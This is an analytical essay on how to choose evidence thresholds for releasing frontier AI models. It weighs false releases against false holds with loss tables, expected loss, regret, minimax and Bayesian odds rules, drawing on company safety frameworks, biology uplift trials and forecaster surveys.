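# Regret-based criteria for choosing release thresholds for frontier AI models

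## The release decision and its two kinds of error

A release threshold for a frontier AI model is a rule, fixed in advance, about the evidence a model must show before its developer may release it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and nobody who trains one knows beforehand how much harm it could do in public hands. The developer or a regulator therefore has to choose how much evidence to require. If they require little, more of the dangerous models will be released, and if they require a lot, people will go without harmless models they would have used. Decision theory offers several criteria for comparing thresholds, including average loss, worst loss, the range of circumstances in which a threshold performs acceptably, and regret, which is the gap between a threshold's loss and the loss of whichever threshold would have done best in the circumstances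 that turn out to hold.

Developers have practical reasons to write the rule before the model exists. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, says in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that defences against biological misuse or advanced cyberattacks can take a lot of money and time to build, and that release decisions may become ad hoc without a written threshold. A developer with a finished model and a launch date also has a strong incentive to find the evidence sufficient.

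### Capability, risk and evidence thresholds

The word "threshold" refers to quite different kinds of rules. A *capability threshold* attaches consequences to something a model can do, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. This is the usual kind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, which tests frontier models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies.

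A *risk threshold* limits the probability of a harm of a given size. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples from older industries. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Such thresholds directly limit the harm people care about, but nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably for AI.

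An *evidence threshold* specifies the results a developer must have before releasing a model. The simplest form is a gate, which requires the model to pass at least *r* of *k* tests. A model passes a test if the result supports release, for instance if the model fails to complete a simulated network intrusion or its safeguards withstand a team of hired attackers.

The Frontier Model Forum also lists compute thresholds and outcome-based thresholds. Compute thresholds are based on the amount of computation used in training and serve at best as a first filter for models that need a closer look. Outcome-based thresholds are set by starting from an intolerable result and working back to the scenarios in which a model could cause it.

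A developer can't apply a capability threshold until someone settles what counts as showing that a model is above or below it. For example, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the highest cyber level in its framework. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it had gathered more evidence, run further evaluations and concluded that Astra did meet that level. OpenAI's answer changed because it had more evidence, while the threshold stayed the same.

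*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November securities filing in which Anthropic declared its threshold for automated AI research met, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, in the safety documentation for its newest released model, Anthropic had placed that model below the same threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The two statements are compatible, but they show how much room for judgment a capability threshold leaves when the rule for evidence is loose.

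### How current frameworks word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a High model until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a High model removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical covers, among other things, a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. This second version of the framework dates from April 2025. A separate governance document that OpenAI (2026) published in May to meet Californian and European duties kept it as the foundation, but by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting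 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Google DeepMind words its cyber threshold differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' texts. In version 3.0 of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the trigger is "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". This depends on harm in the world, compared with a world without generative AI, whereas OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do. The same model can therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold and stay below DeepMind's. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, has no cyber threshold. The previous version had put off defining one, and the new version dropped the category. The policy keeps its threshold for automated AI research, which concerns a doubling in the pace at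 which AI capabilities improve. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's broader criticism that this version gives up the company's unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk.

Regulators have mostly let companies decide where to set their thresholds. Under Measure 4.1 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, a developer that signs the Code must set risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and refer to model capabilities (risk estimates are optional), and at least one must be above the model's present level. The Code also calls for a safety margin, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as allowing for improvements after the assessment, evaluations that fail to draw out everything a model can do, and safeguards that users circumvent or switch off. They find that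 company thresholds often have no such margin. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Anterola and colleagues summarize the law's definition of catastrophic risk as a contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

None of these clauses specifies a number of tests or a passing score. METR reports that xAI and the smaller developer Magic rely more heavily than most on quantitative benchmarks, so their policies come closest to a fixed pass-or-fail rule. In other policies, the evidence threshold is implicit in phrases like "sufficiently minimized", and a committee applies it case by case.

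### What the risk-management literature leaves open

Ziosi and colleagues went through the stages of conventional risk management and listed the problems that remain unsolved for frontier AI. Many of these affect release decisions. Developers lack acceptance criteria that are meaningfully tied to actual harms, and they apply their existing criteria inconsistently. Many measure "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline, but the baseline may be human performance, the company's own last model or a competitor's product. If developers accept any release that is only a little riskier than the one before, total risk can rise a lot without any single release looking bad.

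How to combine results across risk areas is also an open problem. A model may be acceptable on cyber risk, borderline on biology and poor on manipulation, and there is no agreed way to decide whether one bad result should make the model unacceptable overall. The list also includes the governance of models that companies use only internally, and the limits of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy in a given setting. Its concerns are that safety cases come from mature engineering fields, cannot rule out unknown risks, and may create a false sense of safety where hazards are hard to model.

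Ziosi and colleagues ask which decision-making approaches can support trade-offs when uncertainty is high and many impacts are hard to quantify. Of the items they list, this is the closest to choosing a threshold. They name several candidates, including cost-benefit analysis, decision trees and methods that stress-test options across many possible futures, and judge their suitability for frontier AI "largely untested". They classify this gap as a mismatch between frontier AI and established risk management, which is worse than a failure to apply known methods. Meanwhile, developers in effect make the trade-off whenever they release or delay a model, usually without writing down what they are trading off.

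### False release and false hold

A release decision can go wrong in two ways. A developer makes a *false release* by releasing a model that is too hazardous, and a *false hold* by withholding or delaying one that is acceptable. Both errors are defined by how hazardous the model actually is, so a developer who consistently follows a sensible rule will still make each error some of the time.

With a fixed number of tests, raising the pass mark reduces false releases but increases false holds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an acceptable model passes each test with probability 0.9, a too-hazardous one passes with probability 0.6, and the tests err independently. If release requires passing 7 of 10 tests, about 38 per cent of the hazardous models are released and 1 per cent of the acceptable ones are held back. Requiring 9 of 10 lowers the false-release rate to 5 per cent but raises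 the false-hold rate to 26 per cent. More tests can reduce both errors. Requiring 16 of 20 gives a false-release rate of 5 per cent and a false-hold rate of 4 per cent, though this improvement depends heavily on the assumption of independence.

False holds do harm, but they get less attention because they leave little evidence. Harm from a released model may show up in the news, whereas nobody can observe that a withheld model would have been harmless. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its new requirements slow its releases and give it greater confidence to move forward, and that it was holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet its standards. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that hold is a false one, and OpenAI may not know either. In cybersecurity, holding a model back sacrifices more than revenue, because a model that helps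 attackers can also help the people who defend hospitals and power grids.

The *loss ratio* is the loss from a false release divided by the loss from a false hold. At a ratio of 20, one false release does as much damage as twenty false holds. For example, if a false release led to a billion dollars of damage, the figure in SB 53, and a false hold cost 50 million dollars in delay, the ratio would be 20. Both figures are guesses, and doubling the first or halving the second would double the ratio. The ratio also depends on who estimates it. The developer bears much of the loss from a hold directly, while other people bear most of the loss from a cyberattack, so a company and a regulator with the same evidence can honestly arrive at different ratios.

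### A small loss table

The developer or regulator must pick one threshold *t* from a list of candidates without knowing which of several hazard scenarios is true. Each scenario *s* is one possibility for how much harm the released model would do. The loss *L*(*t*, *s*) from choosing threshold *t* when scenario *s* is true includes both the harm from releasing the model and what is lost by holding it back.

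The table below has three thresholds and three scenarios. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are in arbitrary units.

| Threshold | Low hazard | Moderate hazard | High hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Middle | 10 | 15 | 60 |
| Strict | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Nearly every model passes the permissive threshold. If the hazard is low, this causes no loss, because users get a harmless model on time. If the hazard is moderate, the released model does 20 units of damage, and if the hazard is high, it does 100.

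The strict threshold is set so high that no model will meet it soon. Its loss is 40 in every column because an unreleased model harms nobody, and withholding it causes the same loss however harmful it would have been. The hold is an error in the low-hazard column and correct in the high-hazard column, but the loss is 40 in both.

With the middle threshold, the outcome depends on the tests, and its figures could arise as follows. Under low hazard, it holds back one model in four at 40 each, which averages 10 across all models. Under high hazard, it releases a third of the models at 100 each and holds back the rest at 40 each, which averages 60. Under moderate hazard, no mixture of releasing at 20 and holding at 40 can average 15, so the additional tests must find faults that the developer repairs. If three models in four are released and repairs cut the harm of each from 20 to about 6.7, the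 releases contribute 5 and the holds contribute 10, for a total of 15.

The losses in the table give a ratio of 100 to 40, or 2.5. Counting only the loss each error adds beyond that of the right decision gives 60 to 40, or 1.5, because holding a highly hazardous model also incurs a loss of 40. This difference in calculation can cause disputes about loss ratios. Both ratios are low for a hazard on the scale that SB 53 addresses, but the small numbers keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

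None of the three thresholds has a lower loss than another in every column, so comparing the losses column by column does not rule any of them out. Putting every loss in one unit also requires a substantial judgement about how many weeks of delay are as bad as a given injury. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a meeting that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held at the AI Action Summit, records the participants' view that thresholds are full of value judgements, which numbers can conceal. The loss table has the same weakness, but it at least lets others see the judgements and object to them.

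### Risk and uncertainty

The table doesn't show how likely each column is. Decision theorists use *risk* for cases where the probabilities are known and *uncertainty* for cases where they are unknown or disputed. (In safety engineering, "risk" usually means the probability and severity of harm, known or not.) An airline regulator's situation is close to risk in the first sense, because there is a long record of flights and the ways aircraft fail are well understood, while the situation of a developer with a new frontier model is closer to uncertainty.

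A single decision can involve both. The figures in the middle row depend on how often a model of a given hazard passes the tests, which evaluators can estimate, at least roughly, by running the tests on models whose faults they know or have planted. However carefully they estimate that rate, they can't derive from it the probability that the new model belongs in the high-hazard column.

The distinction between risk and uncertainty is a matter of degree and varies by domain. Participants at the summit noted that cybercrime is an established problem while risks from AI autonomy are newer, and they warned against holding every domain to the same standard when the evidence differs so much. Some also objected to treating AI as a special case, because the nuclear industry was new too when it began to discuss thresholds. They may be right about where AI will end up, but the comparison does not give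 developers probabilities to use this year.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and he rejects the comparison to a throw of dice with a set chance of disaster. This is a further reason to distrust a single fixed probability. If he is right, the probability of the high-hazard column partly depends on the threshold, since developers who expect a demanding test will build differently from those who expect an easy one. The table treats the scenarios as given, which is a reasonable simplification for a model that is already trained but much less reasonable for a rule meant to govern models over several years.

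If the probabilities are agreed, a decision-maker can use them to weight the possible scenarios and compare the average result of each option. If they aren't, the decision-maker must either adopt somebody's probabilities or use a criterion that doesn't need any, such as minimax loss, minimax regret or satisficing robustness. Few publications apply minimax regret to AI release. Much of the theory comes from statistics, where the problem is to choose a decision rule before seeing the data, and from economics, where a planner must choose a policy whose effects are only partly known. The closest practical problem is in software reliability, where engineers deciding how long to test a program before shipping it could use counts of the failures they had already found.

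## Setting the threshold by expected loss

The expected loss of a threshold is its average loss over the hazard scenarios, weighted by each scenario's probability. A decision-maker who uses this criterion assigns each scenario *s* a probability *p*(*s*), sums *p*(*s*) × *L*(*t*, *s*) over all scenarios for each candidate threshold *t*, and adopts the threshold with the lowest sum.

A harm that will probably happen deserves more weight than an equally bad one that almost certainly won't, and a decision-maker without probabilities can't make that distinction. A regulator also reviews many models over the years. If its probabilities are roughly right, the rule with the lowest expected loss will come close to the lowest total loss, because lucky and unlucky reviews largely offset each other. This argument weakens as the possible harm grows, because a large enough loss would leave no later reviews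 to offset it. Expected loss also gives test results a clear role, since they change the probabilities, and a large enough change in the probabilities changes the choice.

### Probabilities for the loss table

Suppose a developer gives low hazard a probability of 0.80, moderate hazard 0.15 and high hazard 0.05. Like the losses in the table, these probabilities are invented for illustration. The permissive threshold has an expected loss of 0.80 × 0 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 100 = 8. The same calculation gives 13.25 for the middle threshold and 40 for the strict one. The permissive threshold has the lowest expected loss, even though it has the largest single loss in the table, because the developer considers that loss unlikely.

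The answer changes if high hazard becomes more probable. In the next table, the probability of moderate hazard stays at 0.15, and probability shifts from low hazard to high.

| Threshold | High hazard 0.05 | High hazard 0.30 | High hazard 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 8 | 33 | 63 |
| Middle | 13.25 | 25.75 | 40.75 |
| Strict | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If *h* is the probability of high hazard, the permissive threshold has an expected loss of 3 + 100*h* and the middle one 10.75 + 50*h*. The two are equal at *h* = 0.155. The middle threshold has the lowest expected loss between 0.155 and 0.585, and the strict threshold has the lowest above 0.585.

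To choose the permissive threshold, the developer only needs to be confident that the probability is below 0.155, not that it is exactly 0.05. Mistakes near a switching point also add little to the expected loss. If the probability was actually 0.20, the permissive threshold has an expected loss of 23, which is 2.25 more than the middle threshold's 20.75. Only a large misjudgement adds much. If the probability was 0.60, choosing the permissive threshold instead of the strict one adds 23 to the expected loss.

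### Why expected regret gives the same answer

Regret is each loss in the table minus the lowest loss in its column. The lowest losses are 0, 15 and 40. Weighted by the scenario probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, they average 4.25, the expected loss of someone who could learn the scenario before choosing.

To get from expected loss to expected regret, one subtracts this average from the figure for every threshold. That leaves 3.75 for the permissive threshold, 9 for the middle and 35.75 for the strict. In general, the expected regret of *t* is

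Σ *p*(*s*) *L*(*t*, *s*) − Σ *p*(*s*) min *L*(·, *s*),

and the second sum doesn't contain *t*. Subtracting the same number from every candidate can't alter their order, whatever the probabilities are. A developer who has settled on probabilities therefore gains nothing by switching from loss to regret. Regret becomes a separate criterion only when someone drops the probabilities and looks at the largest regret instead of the average.

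The 3.75 is the most the developer should be willing to give up, in the table's units, to find out which scenario is true before choosing a threshold.

### The odds rule

The same averaging works for a single model once its test results are in. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives a release rule for two hypotheses, that the model poses elevated risk or that its risk is acceptable. Let *P* be the probability of elevated risk after testing. Releasing the model has an expected cost of *P* times the cost of a false release. Holding it has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) times the cost of a false hold. Releasing is at least as good when the first product is no larger than the second, which rearranges to

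*P* / (1 − *P*) ≤ 1/*L*,

where *L* on its own is the loss ratio. The left-hand side is the posterior odds of elevated risk. At a loss ratio of 100, the developer releases the model only if those odds are at most 1 to 100, a probability just under 1 per cent.

By Bayes's rule, the posterior odds are the prior odds (the odds before testing) multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the test results if the model poses elevated risk, divided by their probability if it doesn't. The tests therefore justify release when

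likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (*L* × prior odds).

With even prior odds and a loss ratio of 100, the right-hand side is 0.01, so an acceptable model must be a hundred times as likely as a hazardous one to produce the test results. The formula doesn't depend on those results, so a developer can calculate the required factor before running the tests.

Kaur's derivation assigns no loss to a correct decision, so the ratio in the formula should count only the loss that each error adds. In the running table, that ratio is 1.5 rather than 2.5. This can be checked by ignoring moderate hazard and treating the permissive threshold as releasing the model and the strict one as holding it. Releasing then incurs a loss of 100 with probability *P*, while holding incurs a loss of 40 either way, so releasing is better when *P* is below 0.4, which is odds of 2 to 3, or 1/1.5. A developer who used 2.5 would stop releasing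 at a probability of about 0.29 and hold back some models that would have a lower expected loss if released.

The rule also gives a pass mark for a gate. In the earlier illustration, an acceptable model passes each of ten independent tests with probability 0.9, and a hazardous one with probability 0.6. The last column shows the largest loss ratio at which each result still justifies release, assuming the model is equally likely beforehand to be acceptable or hazardous.

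| Tests passed out of 10 | Likelihood ratio | Largest loss ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.017 | 58 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 3.7 | 0.27 |

At a loss ratio of 20, the developer must require all ten passes. If past experience suggests that only one model in ten is too hazardous, the prior odds fall to 1 to 9 and nine passes are enough. At a ratio of 100 and even odds, no result on ten tests would justify release, so the developer needs more tests. Passing 19 out of 20 would suffice.

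### How many clean trials a release needs

Kaur's main examples concern benchmarks, which are fixed lists of prompts designed to draw harmful answers out of a model. A trial is clean if the answer is harmless. Suppose a model of elevated risk answers a fraction *p* of the prompts harmfully and an acceptable model answers half as many that way. If the trials are independent, the likelihood ratio after *n* clean trials and no harmful ones is

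[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*.

For a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, the likelihood ratio has to fall to 0.01. Kaur finds that this takes 915 clean trials at a harm rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 at 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000. Of the eight public test suites in the paper, the largest has 2,100 items and AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, has 520. A suite of feasible size can therefore support a release when harmful answers are fairly common, but existing suites are far too small when such answers are rare. With 520 clean answers at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the likelihood ratio is 0.77, which lowers a developer's probability of elevated risk from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent.

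These sample sizes assume that results on different prompts are independent, but prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so the real requirement is higher. The sizes also depend on the assumption that acceptable models have half the harm rate of hazardous ones, which Kaur chose because claimed reductions of that size are common in safety reports. The sample size of 9,204 would fall to about 4,600 if acceptable models never gave a harmful answer, and rise to about 46,000 if their harm rate were nine-tenths of the hazardous rate.

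The halved rate is hard to reconcile with a loss ratio of 100. If harm is proportional to the harm rate, an acceptable model does half the damage of a hazardous one. The loss from a false release is then the hazardous model's damage minus the benefits of release, and the loss from a false hold is the benefits minus half that damage. The first loss is a hundred times the second only if the benefits are about 50.5 per cent of the hazardous model's damage, which would make releasing even the acceptable model barely worthwhile. A developer who thinks false releases are a hundred times worse than false holds probably has in mind models whose harm rates differ by much more than a factor of two, and should choose the rates accordingly.

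An error in the estimated loss ratio has a limited effect on the required sample size, which grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. Raising the ratio from 100 to 1,000 increases the requirement for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from 9,204 clean trials to about 13,800. By contrast, a harm ten times rarer needs ten times as many trials. The prior odds enter the formula in the same way as the loss ratio, so a tenfold error in them has the same effect.

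Improving a test helps more than lengthening it. Kaur considers an expert campaign that draws out harm from 90 per cent of hazardous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. Each failed campaign cuts the odds of elevated rather than acceptable risk by a factor of nine, and three independent failures are enough to meet the 0.01 standard. A campaign that succeeds against 90 per cent of hazardous models but 85 per cent of acceptable ones is nearly worthless by comparison. To tell which kind they have, evaluators need to estimate how often the campaign succeeds against acceptable models and also try it on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the success rate against them.

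For rare harms without such a test, the release decision depends almost entirely on the developer's prior. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, 520 clean answers change the odds of elevated risk by less than 3 per cent. With a loss ratio of 100, a developer who initially put the probability of elevated risk at 0.5 per cent would release the model even without testing it, while one who started at 5 per cent would hold it even after a perfect score. Catastrophic misuse may well be one of these harms, though Kaur notes that nobody has measured its base rates.

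### Risk thresholds and the trouble with estimates

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that frontier AI developers adopt risk thresholds. It is separate from the summit account of the same title. Such a threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

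A developer can compare a finished model's estimated risk directly with the limit. Koessler and colleagues favour using the limit to set a capability threshold instead. After setting the limit, the developer traces the paths by which a capability could lead to harm and looks for the level of capability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and staff test models against it.

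Two of their arguments for the proposal also support using expected loss. A limit on capability may restrict a harmless skill, which a limit on harm would allow. And if a developer measures biology and cybersecurity risks in the same unit, it can avoid spending heavily on a small risk while neglecting a larger one.

A risk threshold limits harm but does not account for the losses from delaying a release, so it covers only part of an expected-loss calculation. Koessler and colleagues consider such losses when they say that the threshold should depend on the benefits of the activity and the cost of reducing the risk. The loss from a delay depends on how long it lasts and what the developer learns in the meantime.

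Regulators elsewhere don't always weight deaths equally. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear rule that allows accidents with 10 deaths a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year and accidents with 100 deaths a probability of 1 in 10 million. An accident ten times as large has to be a hundred times as rare, so the rule is much stricter on large accidents than a limit on expected deaths would be. Expected loss can accommodate this preference if the decision-maker states it openly. Someone who considers one accident with 100 deaths worse than ten accidents with 10 deaths each can enter a larger loss for it, since a table that only counts deaths will not reflect their view.

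They worry mainly that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and rare catastrophes are hard to estimate in any field. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack and how. They add that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend that, until the estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform release decisions but not determine them.

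### How wide the estimates are

The best recent evidence comes from a biology trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). In the trial, 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading language models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off, and gave the other 76 only the internet. In the group with the models, 5.2 per cent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

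Too few people finished for this comparison to be informative. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have lowered novices' success rate somewhat or more than doubled it.

An interval like that matters if the probabilities it implies fall on both sides of a switching point. As a crude illustration, suppose the probability of high hazard would be 0.08 if the models gave no help and rises in proportion to the help they give. The estimate of 1.42 then gives a probability of 0.11, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.21. In the running table, the permissive threshold has the lowest expected loss at the central estimate, and the middle threshold has the lowest at the upper end. If the starting probability is 0.05 instead,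 the upper end is 0.13 and the permissive threshold has the lowest expected loss across the whole interval.

The interval also omits much of the uncertainty. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with models from roughly the same period. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Its lower end is just above the upper end of the earlier interval. The two figures measure different things, and neither measures the probability of an attack. A developer who has to turn them into a hazard probability must also judge which task resembles the real threat, and the uncertainty in that judgment is larger than either interval shows.

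The laboratory result may also be out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In their comparison, 2026 models gave more accurate advice. Hong and colleagues had warned against using their own figure as a worst-case estimate. Repeating the trial for every release is hardly possible. One of the organisers says in a post published by METR (2026) that it took four people more than a year and cost 1.9 million dollars, and that developers launched four new frontier models while it ran. The organiser suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the faster tests, but only for releases that a developer can at least partly reverse.

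Asking experts produces even wider ranges. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions in many fields) before the trial's results came out. Their median forecast for novices with models was a 27 per cent success rate on the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40 per cent.

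Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, and the middle half ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200. The question covers every human cause, not just AI, so the answers should not go straight into a release rule. But if a release decision depended on forecasts with this spread, the choice of forecaster could decide it. A regulator with a loss ratio of 1,000 would release at any probability below about 0.1 per cent, so it would release on the forecast at the low end of the middle half and withhold on the one at the high end.

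Cybersecurity has more incidents to learn from, though the estimates still rest on judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a method for estimating a range for the expected annual harm from a given kind of attack. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one kind, ransomware aimed at smaller businesses. For the others, language models simulated the expert panel. The researchers acknowledge that extreme events are hard to estimate this way and that some decision-makers would rather know the probability that harm exceeds a given level than the average harm.

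If a developer minimizes expected loss but is unsure of the probability of high hazard, only the average of the possible values affects the choice of threshold. A developer who is certain that the probability is 0.05 will choose the same threshold as one who thinks it equally likely to be 0 or 0.10. Critics often object that the criterion therefore treats a figure based on decades of flight records the same way as one guessed in a meeting.

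### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians, who hold that decision-makers should attach probabilities to whatever they're unsure about, answer that a developer who avoids stating probabilities still relies on them. Koessler and colleagues observe that developers already make such judgements implicitly, and the running table provides an example. If moderate hazard has a probability of 0.15, a developer who adopts the strict threshold makes the same choice as an expected-loss minimiser who gives high hazard a probability of at least 0.585. The developer may not believe high hazard is that likely, and may simply refuse to gamble with other people's safety. But critics can ask whether anyone does believe it, and if nobody does, the developer needs another reason for the choice. Even drawing up the table involves a judgement about probabilities, because leaving out a scenario has the same effect as giving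 it a probability of zero.

A stated probability can also be publicly shown to be wrong. Parry and colleagues gave their forecasters the trial's results and asked for new estimates. Of the 65 who responded, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent and the estimates moved closer together, though the trial can't explain all of the change because the forecasters had also seen one another's estimates by then. Before seeing the results, they had also said what would raise their estimates. If a later trial found a success rate of 25 per cent with models and 5 per cent without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7 per cent. A regulator can use such a commitment, which a phrase like "sufficiently minimized" does not provide.

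Kaur's proposed reporting template would make developers disclose the numbers the release rule depends on. Evaluators would state the loss ratio and the prior odds next to the test results. Developers currently disclose much less. In nine of their public documents, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

Publishing the inputs doesn't remove the incentive to choose convenient ones. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to have different assessors estimate different steps towards a biological attack, which makes the overall estimate harder to manipulate. A developer could also publish the switching points along with its probability estimate. An outsider with no opinion on whether the probability of high hazard is 0.05 or 0.08 may well have one on whether it is safely below 0.155.

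This reply is convincing when people's estimates differ but all fall on the same side of a switching point. It is much less convincing when a developer can say only that the probability of high hazard is between 0.05 and 0.60. Each of the three thresholds has the lowest expected loss somewhere in that range, so to choose among them by averaging, the developer must first decide how much weight to give each part of the range.

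## Setting the threshold by the worst case

A developer who can say only that the probability of high hazard is between 0.05 and 0.60 may prefer a criterion that needs no probabilities. The best known is minimax loss, which comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. The developer finds the largest loss each candidate threshold could incur in any hazard scenario, then chooses the threshold whose largest loss is smallest. Authors who count gains instead of losses call the same criterion maximin.

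In the running table, the largest losses are 100 for the permissive threshold, 60 for the middle one and 40 for the strict one. Minimax loss therefore selects the strict threshold, which had by far the highest expected loss when the probability of high hazard was 0.05.

In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Wald considered this rule a reasonable solution when the decision-maker has no prior probabilities or doesn't know them. He also showed that, under fairly general conditions, it minimizes expected loss for the least favourable prior, the one under which the best available choice has the highest expected loss. In the running table, certainty of high hazard is such a prior. The best threshold then loses 40, and no other prior can raise that figure because the strict threshold never loses more. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) criticizes the rule for being extremely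 pessimistic in every situation.

Wald's criterion assumes the worst scenario but averages over test results. The middle threshold's 60 is an average over the hazardous models it releases and those it holds back. Assuming the worst about test results too would raise the 60 to 100, and every threshold that might ever let a hazardous model through would then be rated as bad as releasing everything.

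### The argument from catastrophe

The case for this pessimism is strongest when the worst outcome is catastrophic and permanent, because no later reviews could offset it. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out that even a disastrous construction project will not kill a billion people, but they put the upper limit of harm from frontier AI at extinction. (Their essay is part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, series in which authors speak for themselves.) A developer that wrongly holds back a model can still release it later, although it cannot recover the benefits lost in the meantime.

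Missing probabilities are another reason to set the threshold by the worst case. Bayesians reply that every choice implies some probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, grants this but denies that it settles the matter. An observer could infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs still don't know how likely the dangers they face really are. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist might, if pressed, give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the number. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a better basis for choosing between 10 and 60 per cent as the probability of horrific harm from AI within 50 years.

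A developer also takes the risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it. Collman and colleagues ask how much remaining risk OpenAI is willing to accept "on humanity's behalf". In an average, small gains for many users can outweigh deaths among strangers, and many people think a company has no right to make that trade. But holding a model back also affects people who had no say, such as a hospital that could have used it to find flaws in its systems. So anyone who defends the strict threshold on these grounds must believe that causing harm is worse than withholding help.

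### When maximin is sensible

The political philosopher John Rawls recommended maximin only under three conditions, as Sunstein recounts. The chooser lacks reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face outcomes under the other options that hardly anyone could accept. Stephen Gardiner based a precautionary principle for regulation on these conditions. In his example, option A brings either 100 dollars or a bullet, and option B brings either 50 dollars or a slap on the wrist. Without probabilities, B is the sensible choice because the extra 50 dollars matter little compared with the risk of being shot.

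Sunstein accepts the reasoning but worries that it is trivial, because almost anyone would remove a possible catastrophe if it meant giving up almost nothing. Real precautions require large sacrifices. He writes that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, so the condition of caring little about gains is not met.

Sunstein rejects the common objection that maximin only suits people with infinite risk aversion, because it assumes the chooser knows the probabilities and disregards them. Maximin is meant for choosers who don't know them. The objection has some force when they know a range. If the probability of a terrible outcome is between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, accepting any sacrifice to avoid it seems excessive. Sunstein thinks regulators usually know such a range, though in exotic cases they may know nothing about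 the probabilities.

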